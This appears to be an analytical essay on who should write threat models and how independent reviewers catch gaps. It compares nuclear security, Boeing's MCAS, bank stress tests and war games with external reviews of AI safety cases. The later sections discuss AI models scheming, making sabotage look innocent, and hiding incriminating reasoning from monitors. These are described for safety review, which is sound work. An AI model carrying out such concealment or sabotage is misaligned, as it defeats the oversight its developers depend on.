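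Cowley and Byrne (2005), in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, used this task to see whether it matters whose theory people are testing. They gave 32 members of the public, none of whom knew the real rule, the same wrong guess, "even numbers ascending in twos". They told half that it came from an imaginary participant called Peter, and the other half that it was their own.

Of the tests that people ran on Peter's guess, 32 per cent were real attempts to refute it, like 5-10-15, compared with 7 per cent for people testing "their own" guess. The gap is large, but with so few people it was not statistically reliable.

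Participants then decided whether to keep the guess. Ten of the 16 people testing Peter's guess gave it up, compared with four of the 16 testing their own. Cowley and Byrne describe this difference as reliable, but it is borderline. By an exact two-sided test, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time if ownership made no difference.

The experiment is therefore suggestive at best, and it could either understate or overstate the effect of real authorship. The participants "owned" the guess only because an experimenter had just told them so, whereas an engineer may have spent a year on a defence and told the board that it works. But after that year, the engineer probably also knows some of the defence's weaknesses.

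In an earlier experiment, Cowley and Byrne had 64 people test Peter's guesses and told some of them the real rule. When the guess was wrong, 90 per cent of the tests by people who knew the rule were real attempts to refute the guess, compared with 22 per cent of the tests by people who didn't. Knowing the rule made much more difference than ownership did in the other experiment.

That isn't surprising, since it's easy to find a counterexample once somebody has told you the answer. But it suggests that an outsider with no particular suspicion will mostly run reassuring tests, as the author would. A reviewer who has seen employees steal files at another company has a specific doubt to test.

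Just telling authors to be critical may not achieve much. In a 1996 study by Fenna Poletiek, which Cowley and Byrne recount, people made their own best guess about the rule, and some were told to try to get it rejected. Even so, they expected 86 per cent of their tests to support the guess. Many proposed numbers that didn't fit their guess, but they expected the experimenter to say that the numbers didn't fit the rule either, which would have confirmed the guess.

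This casts some doubt on Leveson's proposal that analysts should try to show a system is unsafe, at least if the analysts built it. The participants' behaviour may have been rational, because if they had already made their best guess, they had no better theory to test it against.

### Rejecting your own argument

A safety case is an argument, and Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, found a way to make people judge their own arguments as if they were a stranger's. They recruited 237 Americans online and gave them five short logic problems. For each problem, participants picked one of five answers and explained their choice.

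The participants then went through the problems again. For each one, they saw a reminder of their own answer next to another person's answer and explanation, and could change their minds. On one problem, the experimenters secretly presented the participant's own argument as the other person's, and the reminder showed an answer the participant had never given.

Among people who didn't report noticing the swap, 56 per cent rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 per cent of their arguments for right ones, so they weren't just being contrary. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figures were 69 and 43 per cent.

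More people also ended up with the right answer, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters had attributed the right answer to everyone who had originally been wrong. In the first experiment, 41 per cent of the people who missed the swap had started with the right answer. If everyone who missed the swap had kept the answer attributed to them, 59 per cent would have been right, compared with the 62 per cent who were.

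In the second experiment, participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Few did. On the problem that the experimenters later swapped, participants changed 17 per cent of wrong answers and 13 per cent of right ones, a difference too small to mean much. So writing out their reasons did little to help people find their mistakes. This result is hard to apply directly to a safety case, which takes months and has several readers, but it is a reason to doubt that engineers will find the gaps in their threat model simply by writing it up.

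About half the participants in each experiment said they had noticed the swap, and Trouche and colleagues left them out of the main results. The excluded participants had done better on the problems. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that a sceptic could therefore say some of the remaining participants just weren't paying much attention. The engineers who write threat models are presumably more like the participants who noticed.

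The experiment is also hard to apply to choosing a reviewer, because after the swap the argument seemed both to come from someone else and to contradict the participant's own answer. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Trouche and colleagues think disagreement explains much of the result, because earlier research had found that people are also lenient towards other people's arguments when they like the conclusion.

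If that is right, an outsider who already believes the model is safe may read the company's safety case almost as generously as the company does. An employee who doubts that the model is safe could be the better critic, if free to say so. But critical readers also reject good arguments. These participants rejected more than 40 per cent of their own sound arguments, so a company with a tough reviewer can expect to spend some time defending things it got right.

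### Software testers and the specification

Most of these tasks took minutes and had little to do with anyone's job. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, ran two experiments on a more practical task. People of varying expertise tested software against a specification, a document that describes what a program is supposed to do. They mostly checked the functions the specification described and neglected what it left out. Greater expertise and more complete specifications reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

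A specification might tell testers that a program accepts dates between 1 January and 31 December. They try a date in March, and it works. The bug appears when somebody types 30 February, which the specification doesn't mention.

In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) had testers talk aloud as they worked. The specification largely determined which ideas the testers came up with. The researchers concluded that positive test bias could seriously harm the quality of testing.

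Like the fault tree experiment, these experiments mainly test how a document affects the person reading it. They don't compare programmers testing their own code with outsiders testing the same code. They suggest that if an AI company gives independent testers its own threat model, the tests may not be very independent. Adding the dishonest employee to the threat model might improve the tests even with the same testers.

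People can also misjudge how well their own checks work. Strigini's *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* mentions an experiment in which software engineers believed they found more bugs by running a program than by reading its code, when the records showed the opposite. Published machine-learning defences have often failed when people other than their authors tested them.

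### From students to threat modellers

Strigini reviewed research of this kind to see what engineers could learn from it, and drew cautious conclusions. Most participants in controlled studies are lay people, often students, and experiments on experts are harder and more expensive. Strigini treats the results as counterexamples to the idea that people can generally trust expert intuition, and as warnings about the kinds of task that lead to mistakes. The results can't be used to predict how often a particular expert will be wrong.

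Some psychologists think the experiments make people look worse than they are. Gerd Gigerenzer, for example, argues that people reason much better about frequencies than about the probability of a single event, so some apparent biases come from badly posed questions. This could explain some of the overconfidence results, but it doesn't explain the fault tree result very well, because participants were already asked for a number of trips out of 100.

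Experience should help when experts see many similar cases and find out what happened in them. Mechanics get such feedback constantly, yet they still missed more than half of what the experimenters had removed from the fault tree. People who write threat models for AI have far fewer cases to learn from and may never find out which scenarios they left out. They are probably not much better than mechanics at noticing gaps, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments included them.

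The experiments also provide very little evidence about incentives. Nobody in Cowley and Byrne's study would have lost a bonus or delayed a product by giving up a guess about numbers. If bias appears even when people have nothing at stake, it could be worse when they have something to lose. But companies can also reward people for finding problems, and these studies can't show how well that would work.

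A more direct test wouldn't be very hard to run. Researchers could describe the same AI system to 60 security engineers and ask half of them to design defences before listing the ways someone could steal the weights. The other half would only list the threats. Judges who didn't know which group wrote each list could pool the threats and decide which ones each design would stop. The researchers could then calculate what share of the stopped threats and what share of the unstopped threats each designer had listed, and compare both with the shares listed by engineers who had designed nothing. The results could replace the made-up 0.9 and 0.4 in the planner example, at least for engineers who had spent an afternoon on a design. Reproducing the effect of a year's work and a release date would be much harder.

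### Pre-mortems

A company that doesn't want to pay for a second author could try a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. At the stolen-weights company, the person running the session might say that it is next March, a competitor has a copy of the model, and everyone has ten minutes to write down how it happened. Nobody has to criticise the plan openly, because everyone has been told to assume it failed.

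The psychologist Gary Klein, who developed the technique, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. The experiments don't really support this very popular figure, because they studied how people explain events, not whether the explanations turn out to be correct.

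They also found that imagining an event in the past instead of the future made little difference, but certainty mattered more. When people took it as given that the event happened, their explanations were longer and contained a higher proportion of specific actions and incidents. This gives some support for telling engineers that the weights have been stolen instead of asking whether they might be, but it doesn't show that the engineers will correctly identify who would steal them.

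Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic and compared the pre-mortem with other ways of evaluating the plan, such as listing its pros and cons, listing only its cons, or writing a general critique. The pre-mortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most.

Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, and the overconfidence experiments suggest that many planners are too confident. But becoming less confident in a plan isn't the same as finding a threat it missed. The participants also hadn't written the flu plan, so the experiment doesn't show how a pre-mortem affects people reviewing their own plans. Klein was testing his own technique, so an independent replication would be useful.

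A pre-mortem takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway. How much it helps probably depends on what the engineers read beforehand. If they first read the company's list of four remote routes, they may well explain the theft with a fifth way of hacking the network.

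## What happened in other fields when the defender shaped the threat

Unlike the people in those experiments, nuclear plant owners, aircraft makers, banks and armed forces have to pay for their defences. Investigators have sometimes recorded how the description of the threat changed as these organisations prepared for it. These cases are well known because something went wrong or looked suspicious, so they can't show how often such changes happen. They are more useful for working out the cause, which could be who described the threat, what someone stood to gain from a milder description, or poor checking.

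### The design basis threat at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants must be able to stop an attack that their regulator has described in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes this description, called the "design basis threat", and specifies the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The plant's owner then designs the defences, hires the guards and pays for everything, so on paper the threat and the defences come from different organisations.

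In April 2003, the NRC revised the threat in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, describes how. The NRC's threat analysts wrote a draft from intelligence about terrorist attacks around the world. In January 2003 they showed it to the nuclear industry, state governments and other federal agencies. To save time, the same analysts discussed the draft with the industry while they were still studying the intelligence. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to several parts:

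| Part of the draft | The industry's objection | What the analysts then recommended | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a vehicle bomb | Too unlikely, and some plants lacked the land to keep vehicles far enough away | The smaller bomb that the industry had proposed | Accepted the smaller bomb |
| Weapons | One would make existing bullet-resistant shields obsolete; another would cost $1–7 million per site to defend against | Dropped several and kept others | Dropped two more |
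| A violent insider | $2–8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept the insider | Kept the insider, but let plants count staff screening as making one less likely |

GAO found that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. NRC officials replied that further analysis, not the industry's objections, had persuaded them. GAO didn't settle which account was right, but thought the NRC had at least created the appearance of defining the threat by what plants could afford.

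The analysts had good evidence for including the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners' joint decision gave no reason for removing them, though one commissioner wrote that they were typical of an "enemy of the United States". Under a 1967 rule, plants don't have to defend against such enemies. According to NRC officials, the rule's authors had been thinking of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. Another commissioner had wanted to keep one of the weapons because he thought plants could afford to defend against it. His position was stricter, but whether plants can afford a defence has no bearing on whether terrorists have the weapon.

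GAO accepted that NRC commissioners may consider what private guards can reasonably handle, and asked them to write down their criteria. The NRC resisted because detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion.

The Department of Energy used similar intelligence to define the threat to its own sites, and it included several weapons that the NRC left out. This counts against a simple argument against joint authorship, because the department had to protect those sites itself. However, it was spending public money and had no shareholders to answer to.

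Incentives explain this case better than authorship does. The NRC's analysts had no plants to defend, but while they were still deciding whether to list a weapon, they heard what defending against it would cost from the people who would have to pay. GAO wanted a different office to collect the industry's views. The NRC partly adopted this. GAO later recorded that the analysts would give senior managers an initial assessment, and only then would another branch make the first evaluation of the industry's comments.

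A regulator that defined the threats AI companies must defend against would probably face the same lobbying and have weaker evidence. The NRC's analysts had very little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants, but they could at least look up the size of previous vehicle bombs. An AI regulator could look up much less about models that deceive their developers, so arguments about cost could more easily influence its judgement. The nuclear case can't show that the changes did any harm, however, because no terrorist group has attacked an American plant in the way the analysts imagined.

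Defenders can prepare too narrowly for an official threat. During one mock attack that GAO observed, guards left positions covering a breach in the perimeter once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat specified, although a real attack could have involved more. The plant's owner spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and the plant did better in a second exercise.

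### Who plays the attackers

The NRC tests plants with "force-on-force" exercises, in which mock attackers try to reach equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the NRC, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that by 1998 the attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though owners had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman says the NRC supplied the attackers in those years, but according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), the industry supplied them, sometimes from the tested plant's own guards, and the NRC chose their targets. If the Inspector General is right, attackers supplied by the industry, who had reason to go easy, still succeeded at nearly half the plants when the NRC chose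 the targets.

In 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute hired the security company Wackenhut to provide a permanent team of mock attackers. Wackenhut already guarded about half the country's nuclear plants. POGO, a watchdog group, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that this was "a blatant conflict of interest". The attackers could go easy on their colleagues, and NRC staff wondered whether they would be more aggressive at plants that competitors guarded.

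Wackenhut had the attackers' manager report directly to the chief executive, recruited about a third of the team from other firms, and kept attackers away from the plants where they normally worked. The NRC Office of the Inspector General considered these steps reasonable but pointed out that they were voluntary and couldn't guarantee separation. In March 2006, the manager moved to another job at Wackenhut.

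Investigators from the Inspector General's office watched exercises at three plants and found no sign of cheating. NRC staff had picked the targets and approved the attack plans, and NRC contractors followed the attackers. Still, the worry about cheating was plausible. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* covers an inquiry into mock attacks at Energy Department sites. A Wackenhut subsidiary admitted that two guard supervisors had seen the plans a day early, but said they were standing in for absent colleagues who had already reviewed the same material.

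The industry's objection during planning is more revealing than the conflict of interest itself. Its representatives had opposed a single national team because, with practice, the members would become good enough to exceed the design basis threat.

So Wackenhut's double role seems to have done little visible damage while the regulator controlled the scenario and watched closely. The NRC is now giving up some of that control. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed letting plants write the detailed scenarios, subject to NRC approval, using targets, attack routes and attacker capabilities that the NRC had chosen. The staff also planned to evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that would limit how many features of the design basis threat an exercise could combine. The staff would stop staging some tactics that are hard to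 simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings, and look for those weaknesses in other inspections.

The commissioners went further in April. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), plants will run the exercises themselves after the current three-year cycle, and the NRC will observe. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), NRC official Jeremy Groom defended the plants' larger role: "They know their facilities better than we do." Wilkinson made the same argument about oil platforms. Groom added that the NRC would still pick the target.

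Lyman thinks the change is legally dubious and notes that 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year. He recalls that David Orrik, who led the tests in the 1990s, dismissed a similar plan as "rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

A new definition of sabotage could matter as much as new exercises. The NRC estimates that its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years while keeping protection against credible threats. Lyman says that if terrorists caused a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, the rule would not count it as "radiological sabotage" as long as projected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. A plant could then meet its security standard without being able to prevent such an attack.

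The Wackenhut case is mildly encouraging for an AI company that wants the same contractor to build its safeguards and attack them. It suggests that the company's board, or a regulator, should at least choose the targets and watch the attempts. But following mock attackers around a power station is easier than judging how hard a red team tried to break a model.

### The pilot as a safeguard

Boeing's 737 MAX had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing knew that MCAS might activate by mistake and included this in its hazard assessment, whereas the list of threats in the stolen-weights case left out the dishonest employee.

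Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators at the NTSB, this rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond promptly. The pilots were in effect the mitigation, and Boeing overestimated how much of the risk they would remove.

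Boeing had tested the idea in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, as a faulty MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faults that could cause this, such as a false sensor reading. On a real flight, a false reading could also make the captain's control column shake and trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the airline pilots had several problems to diagnose at once instead of the single one in the simulator.

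A false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the previous flight, switched off the electric trim and landed safely, so Boeing's assumption wasn't absurd. But the NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

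Boeing wrote both the hazard assessment and the software, but joint authorship does not fully explain the mistake, because part of it came from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing based its assumptions on FAA guidance and used them for all its aircraft. In that guidance, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot "will take immediate action" to reduce heavy forces on the controls.

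Boeing also had a financial reason not to look closely. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Congressional investigators found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

Still, weak oversight seems to me the wrong thing to leave out of any explanation, and probably the most important part of this one.

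The FAA let manufacturers rely on an assumption about pilots without telling them how to check whether it held when several alarms sounded together. It also delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* names Boeing's vice-president for safety, security and compliance as the lead administrator of the unit that did this work. The hazard rating determined how strict later safety requirements would be, so a rating that was too low also reduced the scrutiny that might have exposed the error. ISO 26262's rule on reviewing hazard analyses avoids this problem.

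The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and the FAA to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots, with help from experts in human behaviour. None of the seven would have stopped manufacturers from doing the hazard assessments themselves.

This case applies fairly well to AI, because many AI safeguards also rely on a person to take the final step. A company may assume that an employee who sees an alert will stop a misbehaving AI agent within minutes. If it tests this with a single clear alert on a quiet afternoon, it learns little about how the employee would respond on a night when one fault sets off forty alerts. The company could run a more realistic drill without waiting for an accident. Learning from a real failure would be harder than in aviation, where aircraft carry flight recorders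 and investigators have decades of crashes to compare.

### Banks that estimate their own losses

In the European Union's bank stress tests, an outsider writes the threat and the defender estimates the damage. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, explain that the European Banking Authority publishes an imaginary economic crisis, each bank projects its own losses over three years, and supervisors then check the projections closely. Large projected losses are bad for a bank because it may have to hold more capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses).

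Suppose a bank's model predicts losses of €100 million for each percentage point the economy shrinks. One year the regulator's scenario is a 2 per cent contraction, so the bank reports losses of €200 million. The next scenario is a 3 per cent contraction, which would produce losses of €300 million under the old model. But the bank has since revised its model to €70 million per point, so it reports €210 million, barely more than before, even though the scenario is much worse.

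Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, found this pattern when they compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. They estimated how each bank's losses would have changed if it had kept its old models, allowing for changes in the riskiness of its loans. Model changes reduced losses most at the banks that the new scenarios would have hurt most. The changes were larger at banks that relied more on their own models to calculate capital requirements.

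Some of this may be innocent, since a bank whose 2014 model overreacted to bad news would have had good reason to correct it. Niepmann and Stebunovs also cite an earlier study of the 2011 and 2014 tests, which concluded that the results were informative and unbiased. Anyone looking at a single test could miss a problem that appears only when the scenario changes.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, provides stronger evidence about motives. It examines a reform that let German banks use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they needed. Because banks adopted the new system gradually, the economists could compare loans under the old and new rules. The banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates.

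Loans under the new system defaulted more often than loans under the old one, yet banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which they would not have done if they had overlooked the extra risk. Incentives therefore explain this case much better than forgetfulness does.

US regulators leave banks less room to do this in the main stress test. The Federal Reserve writes the scenarios and projects the losses with its own models. Banks have long complained that they can't see how those models work, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on each year's scenarios before using them. Outsiders could then find mistakes in the models, but banks could also adjust their holdings to suit the models and press for milder scenarios, as the nuclear industry pressed for a smaller bomb.

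An AI regulator could have the European problem even if it wrote an excellent threat model. The regulator might tell a company to defend against an employee with valid access, and the company might reply that its controls would stop one 99 per cent of the time. If the regulator assumed a more capable employee the following year, the company could revise its method and arrive at 99 per cent again. Reporting the result under both the old and the new method would show the effect of the revision. Either figure would be much harder to check than in banking, where economists can count thousands of defaults, because nobody has a comparable record of attempts to steal model weights.

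### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran a war game called Millennium Challenge. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people, some in the field and others in computer simulations. The command wanted to test new ideas about fighting wars, many of which it had developed itself. It chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, to lead the opposing red force.

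Van Riper expected the American side to strike first, so he struck before it could. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to keep them off the radio, then attacked the approaching fleet with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, he sank more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They then restricted what red could do, for example by ordering it to expose its air defences and forbidding it to shoot down aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up command of the red force in protest. According to Micah Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), the command later acknowledged in its own report that it had constrained red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

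The organisers had sensible reasons to restart. They had booked thousands of troops for a short time, and those troops still needed to practise landing. Ending the game after the first battle would have taught them very little. The nuclear industry similarly told GAO that exercises would be more useful if mock attackers could go on to test each layer of a plant's defences. Van Riper feared the command would treat the second, scripted result as support for the new ideas, which would be much harder to justify.

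The problem here was oversight, not authorship. Van Riper was close to an ideal challenger because he was independent-minded, knew his subject and sincerely disagreed with the plan. But Joint Forces Command had developed the ideas, hired him and controlled the umpires. It had an incentive to see its ideas succeed, and nobody outside the command could hold it to the first result.

An AI company could easily be in the same position. If a red team gets the weights out on the first morning of a two-week test, the company may reasonably close that route and ask the team to continue, but it should still report in its safety case that the team succeeded on the first morning. This matters more in AI than in most fields because there are so few real attacks to study that staged ones make up much of the evidence.

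### Soviet missiles and Team B

Authors can also exaggerate a threat, especially if they would benefit from a larger defence. In the late 1950s, American officials argued about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles ready to fire, and even the lower estimates had been too high.

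All three services had access to much the same intelligence, so their interests probably explain a good deal of the disagreement. This is also a reason to be cautious about the Pentagon's validated threat reports. Their writers are separate from the programme office but still belong to a defence establishment that can gain from a bigger threat.

In the 1970s, critics accused the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) of the opposite mistake. In the 1960s, it had often underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. In 1976, the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let panels of outsiders examine the same secret evidence and write rival assessments. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet aims under the historian Richard Pipes.

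This was close to having an outsider write a second threat model, and these outsiders had the access that outsiders usually lack. But the organisers had deliberately chosen people who already saw the Soviet Union as more threatening than the CIA did, as the panel acknowledged in its report. The panel concluded that the CIA had underestimated the danger.

Several of the panel's claims held up poorly. Anne Hessing Cahn writes in *Team B* (1993) that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had 235. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of finding American submarines without listening for them, but suggested that it might have done so without the Americans noticing.

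In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own forecasts and found that since the mid-1970s it, too, had repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B had therefore urged the CIA to raise estimates that were already too high. A second opinion can make an estimate worse if the person who commissions it already wants a particular answer.

The choice of members explains Team B's conclusions better than financial incentive does. Some members favoured higher military spending, but they seem to have believed what they wrote, and the organisers picked them for those beliefs. A Senate committee that reviewed the exercise in 1978 complained that the panel represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. Team B's effect on policy is harder to judge, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 also pushed American military spending up.

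The argument about submarines has a parallel in AI. If an author suspects that a model is hiding its intentions, a clean test result could mean that the model is safe or that it hides them well. This reading is reasonable, since a deceptive model could pass the test. But an author who reads every result this way can never find out that they were wrong. It would help if authors wrote down before the test which results would make them less worried.

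Inventing a threat can also do more harm than the planner example suggested. Cold War weapons spending was enormous, and the Soviet Union could respond to new American weapons by building more of its own. An exaggerated account of what a rival country's AI could do might similarly persuade a government or a company to build faster and test less.

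## What outside reviews and incidents show about AI companies' threat models

Nuclear plants and aircraft are only a rough guide to AI companies. Since 2025, outsiders have reviewed several AI developers' own safety arguments and published the faults they found. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. That incident gives some idea of how well a developer's published threat models match what its AI can do.

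The faults can be missing scenarios, weak reasoning or weak evidence. The company in the stolen-weights case missed a scenario, that of a dishonest employee. If it had listed the employee but assumed that well-paid staff don't steal, its reasoning would have been weak. If it had claimed without testing that no employee could copy the weights, its evidence would have been weak. Missing scenarios matter most for deciding who should write the threat model, because they are the hardest faults for a reader to spot. It also matters whether a fault changes the conclusion, since a reviewer can find a dozen faults and still agree that the risk is low.

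### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The company reasoned that a model could cause such harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also had situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. It tested Gemini on tasks that called for these abilities and concluded that the model didn't have both.

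*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0 to record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Google DeepMind clarified the argument's main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise hardly involved.

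The reviewers drew up their own scenarios before comparing them with Google DeepMind's, but they had already read the safety case, so their scenarios weren't fully independent of it. They recommend that reviewers form their own view of the risks first.

Google DeepMind had described three threats, in which a misaligned model sabotages code, research or decisions. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, which doesn't require a misaligned model, staff give an AI model more and more of their work until they no longer understand it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. The reviewers thought this was highly plausible unless the company had robust oversight.

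That scenario is missing if Google DeepMind was claiming that the model could not cause severe harm of any kind, but out of scope if the claim covered only harm through scheming. In the diagram of its argument, the main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which seems to cover accidents too, but the text mostly discusses scheming. The reviewers thought Google DeepMind intended the broader claim, because it was counting on human oversight to prevent severe harm whatever the model's intentions.

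#### Whether accidents count

The main dispute was over stealth. Google DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same level of skill. The reviewers looked for cases where people had caused severe harm without it, and found two:

- **CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024.** The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
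- **Knight Capital, 1 August 2012.** The trading firm installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

Neither company's staff needed any stealth. In each case, one bad change got past the ordinary controls.

Knight Capital is the weaker example because its losses were less than half of $1 billion, one of the reviewers' thresholds for severe harm. The reviewers chose their own thresholds because Google DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm in its safety case.

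The CrowdStrike outage is a good counter-example to the broad claim, since an AI model that sent out the same update by mistake would do the same damage. It's less convincing against the claim about scheming, because a scheming model would have to choose a harmful change, make it look innocent and hide its intentions until the change went out, while an engineer who makes an honest mistake has nothing to hide. Still, the model might need to get only one change through. The outage therefore casts doubt on whether a scheming model would need *top* human-level stealth, but it doesn't show that the model could succeed with none.

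The reviewers objected that Google DeepMind's reasoning about sabotage was weak. Sabotage was already on the company's list, but the company had assumed that it required an exceptional level of skill. It said "threat modelling and examples" supported this assumption, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper.

The reviewers found another weakness in how long the argument was supposed to last. Google DeepMind expected it to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. The reviewers point out that the company would spend that time trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because those abilities also make the models more useful.

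#### What the reviewers couldn't see

The evidence wasn't strong enough for the conclusion. The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. Google DeepMind also hadn't proved that the model was doing its best on the tests.

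The reviewers had no system model, meaning a description of everything that would surround Gemini when people used it, such as its tools, its memory and the staff overseeing it. They built one with eleven components and concluded that Google DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, which makes a big difference to how much damage a faulty model could do.

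The reviewers also lacked Google DeepMind's hazard analysis, if it had one, so some of the apparent gaps may be things its staff had considered but not published. It was also unclear whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it mainly as research. The reviewers applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. That is a little hard on a research paper, but they are open about doing so and praise Google DeepMind for publishing it.

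The reviewers found the safety case incomplete by that standard. They did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, so their review should reduce people's reliance on the safety case more than it raises their estimate of the risk.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had many of their concerns when they first read the paper, especially the more experienced members of the group. This suggests that an experienced reader can find a lot of weak reasoning with fairly little effort if the developer publishes its argument. The group still recommends that developers write their own safety cases and take responsibility for them.

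### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic gave its reviewers far more access. In its October 2025 review, METR accepted the company's conclusion on each of the nine sabotage pathways. It still raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. METR calls an issue significant if it casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't affect the overall conclusion, and critical if it probably does affect that conclusion. It found no critical issues in this review or the next two.

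METR's most useful contribution in 2025 may have been asking Anthropic whether training had put pressure on its model's written reasoning. Anthropic relied partly on that reasoning to judge whether the model was misbehaving, and under such pressure a model might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of its report.

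Anthropic had also commissioned an internal review from Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of its Alignment Stress-Testing team. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) states that both sets of reviewers endorsed the company's risk estimate but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, one of the report's authors says the internal team checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and disagreed with some of the framing.

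Colleagues and outsiders reached much the same verdict, which mildly supports the view that an internal challenger is enough. But METR's questions exposed the mistake about training pressure.

Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with both teams led them to "substantially revise our threat models". This is good evidence that review can change a threat model as well as the argument built on it. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the reviewers, or whether the revisions added scenarios or only described the existing ones better.

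#### Claude Opus 4.6

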